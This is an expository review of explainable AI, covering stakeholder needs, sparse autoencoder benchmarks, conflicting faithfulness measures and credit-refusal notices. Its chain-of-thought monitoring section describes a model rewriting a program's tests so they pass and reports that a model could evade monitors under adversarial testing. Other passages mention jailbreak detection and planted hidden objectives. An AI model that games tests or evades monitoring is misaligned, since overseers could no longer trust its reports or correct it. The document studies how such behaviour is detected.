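Suppose a software update makes the developer's system count every missed payment twice. An applicant with an income of 5, savings of 1 and one missed payment should score 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 but now scores 10 + 1 − 6 = 5. The lender approves the applicant at either score, so the decision doesn't reveal the fault. But the developer can see it in the attribution, where the missed payment scores −6 instead of −3 against the reference applicant, who has no missed payments.

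The loan officer is reviewing the refused applicant with an income of 3, savings of 1 and 2 missed payments. The sufficient reason for the refusal is income and missed payments together. If both entries are correct, the officer can uphold the refusal without checking the savings, because even the maximum savings of 3 would leave the score one point short. If the bank recorded one missed payment by mistake, the correct score is 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 and the applicant should get the loan. The success measure has to count both correct and wrong refusals, because an officer who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score on the wrong ones alone.

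The applicant needs the income figure of 4.5 to plan, but may also want to contest the decision, which calls for a different counterfactual. If the applicant believes the bank wrongly recorded a payment as missed, "one fewer missed payment would have been enough" shows that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. The applicant would also need to know where to send the correction, which can't be learned from the formula.

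All three measures need a comparison group that sees no explanation. A team can run the tests at either of the levels that involve people, using working loan officers or volunteers given invented files. Experiments of this kind have had mixed results, so an explanation can fit the stakeholder's question well and still not help.

Attribution, counterfactual and sufficient reason conflict only if one of them has to be the explanation of the refusal. Once a team has chosen the person and the action, it can compare all three on the same measure, and the best one may not be the one in the table.

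### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

The same approach is used for language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often ask whether the chain of thought is faithful to the model's computation. A company that wants to catch misbehaviour only needs to know whether a monitor, either a person or another model, can detect a specified behaviour by reading the chain of thought.

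Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program, and the model changes the program's tests so that they pass. If the plan to change the tests appears in the model's written reasoning, a monitor can catch it, even if the reasoning leaves out nearly everything else the model computed. Reasoning that described most of the computation accurately but omitted the plan would be more faithful overall, but it wouldn't help the monitor catch the change.

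OpenAI calls this property monitorability. Its documentation for the model GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, defines it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. This operational definition has an identifiable stakeholder (whoever oversees the model), an action (detecting misbehaviour) and a result researchers can score.

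In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to a summary by the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. Overall, leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

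If a monitor detects a behaviour more often with the model's written reasoning than without it, the reasoning is useful for detecting that behaviour, whether or not it is faithful in general. The blog misses this advantage of the method when it objects that OpenAI assumes the reasoning represents what the model is really thinking. The objection is reasonable for behaviours that the evaluations didn't include, because success on one kind of misbehaviour may not carry over to another.

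Success with one model also does not carry over to the next. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that it was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which testers encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

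OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. The drop in monitorability would matter most if a later model misbehaved more.

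Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". After OpenAI released Astra, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Companies could plausibly agree on such a standard without agreeing on what an explanation is, but they would have to agree on which behaviours a monitor must detect, how often, and with how many false alarms.

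### Unknown needs, conflicting needs and useful falsehoods

Stakeholders may not know what they need. A rejected loan applicant who doesn't suspect an error in the bank's records won't ask for information that would reveal one. Mansi and colleagues reduce the problem by asking about actions, but their participants could still only imagine what they would do. A definition tied to known tasks can also miss discoveries. For example, LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on irrelevant words, which a user might not have thought to check.

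Many of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed wanted to change inputs and see what happened. This lets people find some problems they couldn't have named in an interview, and watching them work with a prototype should help too. A team that uses these methods has to treat its first list of needs as provisional and expect to revise its success measures, which makes early results harder to compare with later ones.

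Stakeholders' needs also conflict. Langer and colleagues note that applicants who understand a selection test may be able to game it. In the loan example, someone with an income of 3, no savings and one missed payment scores 3 and is refused. If they know the formula, they can borrow one unit from a relative for a day to raise their recorded savings and bring the score to 4. The applicant's need for a clear explanation then conflicts with the lender's need for a score that predicts repayment. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but made people less willing to accept it.

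Listing stakeholders and their needs reveals such conflicts but doesn't resolve them. Langer and colleagues say that moral and legal considerations have to determine which needs are justified, and the law sometimes settles this by requiring an explanation. Where it doesn't, whoever pays for the system will probably choose which stakeholder's measure of success to use. A lender could truthfully report that its explanations reduced complaints. That would meet the lender's need, but complaints may have fallen only because applicants gave up.

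The hardest objection is that a false explanation can be useful. Sheh and Monteath accept this in some cases. They say that for the service robot, an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept may be better than a true one, provided it is plausible wherever the user is likely to see the behaviour. They don't extend this to explanations used to repair faults, predict how critical systems will behave or hold someone accountable.

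Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "We refuse everyone with two missed payments." The applicant waits until one missed payment drops off the record, applies again with a score of 4 and gets the loan. The explanation worked by the success measure in the table, but it is false, because a high enough income outweighs two missed payments. If the applicant had found a job that raised their income to 4.5 while waiting, the false rule would have discouraged an application that the lender would have approved.

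This approach would have exposed the false rule if the study had included applicants with rising incomes. But a team can keep adding test cases and still miss the situation in which a false explanation does harm. Sheh and Monteath note that many different explanations can match any finite set of decisions, and only one matches the process that produced them. When people will rely on an explanation in untested situations, the team should check its faithfulness separately, even if every stakeholder in the study succeeded at the task.

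## Building methods first, or giving up post-hoc explanation

Agreeing on terms, stating formal problems and studying stakeholders all take time that researchers could use to build methods. Some researchers would build first, because useful methods may show which definitions are worth having. Others think post-hoc explanation of a complex model will fail however carefully researchers define it, and would replace it with interpretable models or better testing of outputs.

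### The case for building first

Deep learning is the usual precedent for building methods first. Engineers found network designs and training methods that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still unfinished. Research on explanation could develop the same way if researchers tried many methods, kept the useful ones and worked out afterwards what they had in common. *Position* describes this view to respond to it, and gives two more arguments for it. One is that practitioners can use a rough method now, while a general framework may take years. The other is that if many existing methods are broken, a theory built around them would be wasted work.

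The case for building methods first is strongest when researchers study model internals as basic science. They don't know what is inside a language model, so it is hard to specify in advance what a correct description would look like.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explainability research lacks the clear measure of progress that deep learning had, so they expect more ad-hoc methods to add to the confusion. They don't ask for a pause in building methods, and their exemption for scientific research on model internals covers a lot of work, since 19% of the papers in their survey were about mechanistic interpretability. The exemption is also hard to apply, because the same tool can be used both to study models and to control them. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are a standard tool for studying internals, but Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the tool's poor results at controlling models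 as a failure.

Their reply is weaker if work on internals does have a measure of progress, and several recent benchmarks try to provide one.

### How sparse autoencoders work

At each layer, a language model represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, its activations. Models seem to represent many more concepts than the list has numbers, so a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder turns the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe training as minimising

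squared reconstruction error + λ × number of non-zero entries

where a larger λ favours fewer entries. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually with the help of another language model. They can then steer the model by raising a feature's value while it writes. If the label "baseball" is right, the text should turn to baseball.

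### Detecting and steering concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether features match their labels. They took 500 concepts from published feature labels for two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and had a language model write texts containing each concept.

In the detection test, each method scores texts for a concept. The result is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, each method is used to bring the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0.

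Difference-in-means, a simple baseline, takes the model's average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts its average activations on texts without it. LoRA, another baseline, fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
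| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Choosing features with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many published labels were poor. It didn't improve steering, so a feature can be a good sign of a concept without being a good way to produce it. Word counts also detected concepts well, without any access to the model. As with the edge filter in the image benchmark, a high detection score doesn't show that a method has found anything about the model, and steering is the better test of that.

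Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is a partial rebuttal. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. The comparison is uneven because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop concepts that had no good match. Prompting also scored higher with Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler labels. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a typical one does. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

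### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will be useful for ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already help with some task that people care about. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included types of jailbreak absent from the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of a layer's activations.

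The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it and also worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse on new prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

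The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. After these results and those of other groups, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that adding autoencoder-based classifiers to a set of simpler ones gave no consistent improvement, and that simple methods detected data flaws about as well as autoencoders did. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

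Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better classifier. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and that its negative result was evidence about interpretability in general. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's "harmful intent". A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The experiment is a fair test of whether autoencoders are useful for this task, but a poor score doesn't prove that they misdescribe the model.

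### Circuits, variables and planted mechanisms

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests explanations by intervening in the model. One part tests proposed circuits, the components and connections a model is thought to use for a task. Researchers run the model on one input but set everything outside the circuit to the values it takes on a contrasting input. If the model's answer hardly changes, the circuit accounts for the behaviour.

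Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model do the task, while others wanted to find every part that affects its behaviour, including parts that hurt its performance. The benchmark has a separate score for each goal.

The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores the result of one step of a proposed algorithm. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying the values at that location from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

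Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. They averaged 54% on Gemma 2 and 55% on Llama 3.1 for the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice science questions, while neurons averaged 63% and 69%. The best method, which learns from the proposed algorithm, averaged 76% and 74%. No method averaged more than 33% on Gemma 2 or 54% on Llama 3.1 for the carry in addition. These low scores could mean that the methods missed the variable or that the models don't add by carrying.

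Planted mechanisms remove that ambiguity. MIB includes a model that researchers trained to complete sentences using a known circuit, so they can check which connections each method finds. A perfect score is 1, and random selection scored 0.44. The best method scored 0.81, but a method that replaces each connection separately and measures the effect scored only 0.28. On the same task in GPT-2, the circuits found by that method matched the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that testing connections separately can miss their combined effects. The result comes from only one planted circuit, so it is a reason for caution rather than a general ranking of methods.

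*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test on synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that are mostly not the true ones.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour, as in an auditing game, where investigators look for an objective that others have trained into a model. Marks reports that in his team's game, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline, so the investigators' success was weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it had first seemed.

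| Test | What counts as explaining | What the answer is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Finding a direction that detects and produces a named concept | Labelled texts and a language model's ratings |
| Harmful requests (Smith and colleagues) | Finding a few features that identify harmful intent in new prompts | Labels for harmful intent |
| MIB, circuits (Mueller and colleagues) | Finding a small part of the model that reproduces its behaviour | The full model's output |
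| MIB, variables (Mueller and colleagues) | Finding where the model stores a step of an algorithm | The algorithm's prediction after a swap |
| Planted circuit (Mueller and colleagues) | Recovering the connections used for a task | The circuit researchers trained into the model |
| Synthetic features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | Recovering the features that make up the data | The features researchers built in |

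### Whether work on internals has a measure of progress

These benchmarks show that the reply to the methods-first view is too strong for work on internals. A leading laboratory changed its priorities partly because of poor scores, which couldn't happen in a field with no signal at all. Scores have also improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, describes gains in finding circuits from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. In the search for variables, more flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better. (That second gain needs care, since a flexible enough method might construct the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.)

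But each of the benchmarks begins with an operational definition, so they don't support building methods without definitions. Mueller and colleagues had to separate two meanings of faithfulness before they could compare anything. In the discussion that Marks joined, one of the DeepMind researchers argued that ad-hoc training procedures are acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what people care about, because machine learning has often succeeded with them. His critic accepted that condition but doubted that automatic scores for interpretability met it. Both allowed that researchers can build methods before they have a theory, provided they already have a good test.

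The results also don't provide a single measure of progress. Selected autoencoder features steer about as well as LoRA in one test, but autoencoder features are no better than neurons in another. The scores don't show that explanations of internals help anyone, so a team that promises safer products needs evidence beyond the benchmark.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because a perfect match would be the model itself. So the explanation is wrong in some cases, and its reader doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features.

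In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add to this argument that simplified explanations tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary, where cases are least obvious and people most need help. For example, if income, savings and missed payments in the lender's formula take only whole values, there are 140 possible applicants. Suppose someone explains the formula with a simpler rule that treats everyone as having savings of 1. The rule matches the formula's decision for 132 of the 140, or 94%. But all eight errors fall among the 24 applicants whose true scores are within one point of the threshold, so the rule is wrong for a third of them.

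Mistaken explanations can also cause false accusations. Afroogh and colleagues describe an explanation that suggested a criminal-justice model depended on race, when the model probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

The argument works better against explanations that imitate a whole model than against narrower claims. "The lender would approve you at an income of 4.5 and refuse you at 4.4" doesn't reproduce the formula, but anyone who can run the model can check that it is exactly right. A sufficient reason can likewise come with a proof. These explanations are incomplete but not necessarily false.

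### Moving beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues want more than a change of model. They limit their criticism to post-hoc explanations of complex models that aim mainly to give users justified trust, and they offer working definitions for their own argument:

- Explainable AI uses a second, approximate model or scores for variables to explain a black-box model.
- Interpretable AI is a model whose workings developers and domain experts can understand directly, and whose variables and mechanisms fit scientific knowledge of the domain.
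- Verification means that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claims about its internal workings.
- Trust is psychological confidence in a system, while reliance is practical dependence on its consistent, checkable performance.

Defining explainable AI as the use of a second model to explain a black box settles much of the dispute. Afroogh and colleagues say that if the second model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box. By that definition, an explanation of a black box is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The clearest exception is a counterfactual that someone has checked against the model, which the definition leaves out.

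They propose four directions for research:

- Interactive AI would have expert communities verify and certify systems.
- AI epistemology would study the scientific basis of AI's claims to knowledge.
- User-sensible AI would adapt systems to particular groups of users.
- Model-centred interpretability would continue the technical study of models, without presenting its findings as explanations of the world.

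The proposal is less radical than its title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues accept that post-hoc tools help developers find faults, so developers could keep using LIME for debugging. They mainly want researchers to stop telling doctors and other users that such tools explain a decision.

Their analogy for verification is paracetamol (acetaminophen), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Clinical trials justify its use. The analogy suits systems whose results someone can check, such as one that makes diagnoses that later tests can confirm. It suits the loan less well, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Afroogh and colleagues write that a system that was right in every case would need no explanation in practice, but a certificate of accuracy wouldn't tell a refused applicant what income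 to aim for next time.

### Limits of interpretable models

Researchers also disagree about what "interpretable" means. A linear model with two features is simple enough to count as interpretable for Moshkovitz and colleagues, even if a suppressor variable makes its weights misleading. The same model might not count under Afroogh and colleagues' definition, which also requires the model's mechanism to make sense to domain experts.

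Researchers who use an interpretable model still have to choose a notion of explanation, as the three answers about the lender's refusal showed. But the lender can calculate each answer exactly from the model's formula, with no approximation error. That is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model wherever one performs well enough.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but they note that large language models have no known interpretable equivalents, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them. Afroogh and colleagues would verify such a model's outputs, and would not deploy it unsafely if attempts to interpret it fail. But verification covers only the situations experts have tested, and companies use language models for far more tasks than anyone can test in advance. A reliable account of a model's internal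 workings would be most valuable in the untested cases, but the benchmark results so far don't show that current methods can provide one.

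## When measures of faithfulness disagree

People who rely on an explanation in untested cases need it to be faithful, whichever strategy produced it. Researchers have several measures of faithfulness, but two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Some measures may be faulty, and researchers can repair those. Alternatively, the measures may disagree because "faithful" can be made precise in more than one way, in which case researchers need to justify the way they chose.

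### The disagreement problem

Researchers studied this kind of conflict between explanation methods before they studied it between measures. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave the problem its name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

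All but one of the interviewees thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that also hold the same position in both. In the loan example, the scores were −6 for missed payments, −2 for income and −1 for savings with one reference applicant, and −3, −4 and 0 with the other. The top two features are the same but in reverse order, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

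The researchers then ran LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, on news articles and on photographs. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

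Some of the disagreement probably arises because the methods estimate different quantities. In the results for defendants, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it, which both estimate how sharply the output responds to a small change in a feature, agreed strongly with each other. So did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which both estimate how much a feature's value contributed to the output. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other.

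In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

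Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity, another word for faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 follow-up, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers can control. More agreement would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Measuring faithfulness is the more principled answer, provided that the measures themselves agree.

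### Three measures and a reversal

Measures of faithfulness often disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare measures for two kinds of explanation, feature attributions and rationales. A rationale is a set of input features, such as words in a text, that are marked as important but not scored individually.

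Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave on input x, such as the probability of the class it chose. Three common measures are:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Infidelity evaluates attributions, written φ. For a change I to the input, φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. This sum is the change in the model's score that the attributions predict. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so lower is better.

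The other two measures apply to a rationale R. Sufficiency is the drop in score when the model receives only R, and lower is better because a good rationale should support the output by itself. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the model receives the input without R, and higher is better because the output should depend on R.

Measures of faithfulness can conflict, as an invented example shows. A model scores how positive a review is, and the review has three words: "excellent" (A), "not" (B) and "bad" (C).

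| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C: "excellent, not bad" | 0.9 |
| A: "excellent" | 0.9 |
| B and C: "not bad" | 0.9 |
| C: "bad" | 0.3 |
| A and B: "excellent, not" | 0.5 |

One explanation of the positive rating picks out A and another picks out C.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A: "excellent" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
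| C: "bad" | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

"Excellent" ranks higher than "bad" on sufficiency because it is enough on its own for a high score. "Bad" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score, while removing "excellent" leaves "not bad", which produces the same score. Few readers, though, would accept "bad" as the reason for a positive rating.

The example is odd in that adding "not" to "excellent" lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that reversals don't depend on such a drop. They construct a model with four yes/no features whose score never falls when a feature is added and is 20 when all four are present. They then compare three attributions, taking the two highest-scoring features in each as its rationale.

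| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on a different measure. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the attribution in the top row predicts those drops perfectly. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of just 1, so the same attribution ranks last on sufficiency. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

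Researchers have reported frequent conflicts between measures on free-text explanations, which Shanklin and colleagues don't cover. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass/fail measures of faithfulness on explanations that four language models wrote for common-sense questions. The measures disagreed on 48% of explanations on average, and on between 36% and 54% depending on the model. Two coin flips would disagree half the time, but the measures may still agree more often than chance would predict, because chance disagreement depends on how often each one passes an explanation. Even so, readers who saw results from only one measure could infer little about the other.

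### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues break each measure down into three choices, which together they call a faithfulness specification:

- which comparisons to make, meaning which altered inputs to set against the original;
- how to assess each comparison, meaning which response from the model counts in favour of the explanation;
- how to combine the assessments into one number.

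Infidelity can be reconstructed by comparing the original input x with altered inputs x − I, where each change I is drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The assessment of each comparison is the squared gap between the score change the explanation predicts and the actual change, with a minus sign so that higher is better. Averaging these assessments gives infidelity with its sign reversed, so both measures rank every pair of explanations the same way.

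They reconstruct eight measures this way, including the following five.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted score change, with a minus sign | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features set to reference values | Score drop, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
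| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Score drop | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Score on the rationale minus the original score | Only one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to features outside the top-ranked ones | Size of the score change, with a minus sign | Average |

The assessment depends on what the numbers in an explanation mean, which a reader can't tell from the numbers alone. For example, a researcher has two lists for the refused loan applicant, who has an income of 3, savings of 1 and 2 missed payments. One list gives the formula's weights (2, 1, −3). The other gives the contributions (−2, −1, −6) relative to the reference applicant, who has an income of 4, savings of 2 and no missed payments. The researcher moves one feature at a time to its reference value and computes each list's infidelity.

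| Feature moved | Applicant's value minus reference value | Actual score difference | Prediction from weights | Prediction from contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Savings | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −6 | −6 | −12 |

The weights have an infidelity of 0, and the contributions have an infidelity of (16 + 4 + 36) / 3, or about 18.7. But if the researcher counts every move as 1, whatever its size, the contributions predict all three differences exactly and the weights don't. Both lists are correct, but the weights have lower infidelity when the researcher reads the numbers as effects per unit, and the contributions have lower infidelity when the researcher reads them as effects of a whole replacement.

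The framework compares a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so Shanklin and colleagues leave out remove-and-retrain tests, which change the model. In these well-known tests, researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model without them and measure how much accuracy falls. Tests that switch off or replace a model's internal components, such as the circuit tests for language models, don't fit for the same reason.

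### Faulty measures or an unfinished definition

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why measures can disagree. First, researchers may hold rival ideas of faithfulness. For example, some may require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, and others only its outputs. Second, researchers may share an idea but make it precise in different ways for different uses. Third, they may agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the eight measures differ mainly for the second reason.

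Their best argument doesn't depend on the reconstructions. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate without knowing exactly what it claims. An explanation that picks out the word "excellent" could mean that the word is enough for a positive rating, which is true in the invented example, or that the rating depends on the word, which is false. A researcher has to decide which claim to test before measuring the explanation's accuracy.

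The argument from the reconstructions is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues observe that all eight measures check an explanation against the model's scores, and conclude that researchers share one standard of accuracy. But the framework includes only measures that use those scores, so this agreement is partly a result of how the measures were selected. They accept this limit and apply their conclusion only to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

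They also argue that the differences can't be measurement errors, because the framework reproduces each measure exactly. That doesn't follow, since a formula can describe a badly calibrated instrument as exactly as a good one. In the review example, comprehensiveness depends on the model's score for "excellent, not", a phrase that hardly anyone would write. The drop to 0.5 might show that the rating depends on "bad", or only that the model handles broken phrases poorly. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the method of removing features is part of the definition or a source of error.

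Other researchers blame the measures. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four of them, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, on decision trees. They trained the trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. They treated the pixels a tree checked to reach its output as a perfect explanation, so they attributed any shortfall in a score to the measure. The best measure was 30% away from the value expected for a perfect explanation. They concluded that current fidelity measures aren't reliable enough for real use.

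The experiment's conclusion depends on what counts as a "perfect" explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored each checked pixel by the tree's impurity criterion, which reflects how well a question separated the training examples. Infidelity measures how well attributions predict changes in the output for one image, and impurity scores need not predict those changes. For example, if a tree's only check on income is whether it is at least 3, lowering income from 6 to 5 leaves the output unchanged, even though the tree used income. These explanations may therefore fail to predict the model's responses, in which case the measures' results were correct.

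Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a high fidelity score as proof that an explanation is faithful in general. It also suggests a way to distinguish faults in a measure from choices left open to researchers. Once a team has fixed the claim, the comparisons and the way of combining them, its result shouldn't depend on anything the claim leaves out. If the ranking changes when the team draws a new random sample, or covers pixels with grey instead of black, the measure is faulty for that claim.

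Azzolin and colleagues, whose work Shanklin and colleagues discuss, go further and doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for graph neural networks, which process data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule. But they also recommend choosing a measure's settings to suit the task, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' view that a score means little until someone states what the explanation is for.

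### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues examine adverse action notices to see how much can be decided from an explanation's use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Congress intended this requirement to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve or correct errors.

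The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees the rule and publishes an official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

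The accuracy requirement makes faithfulness a legal duty, but lenders still need a way to pick the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed one that works in four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use SHAP, with that profile as the only reference, to share out the difference in predicted risk of default among the factors.
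4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

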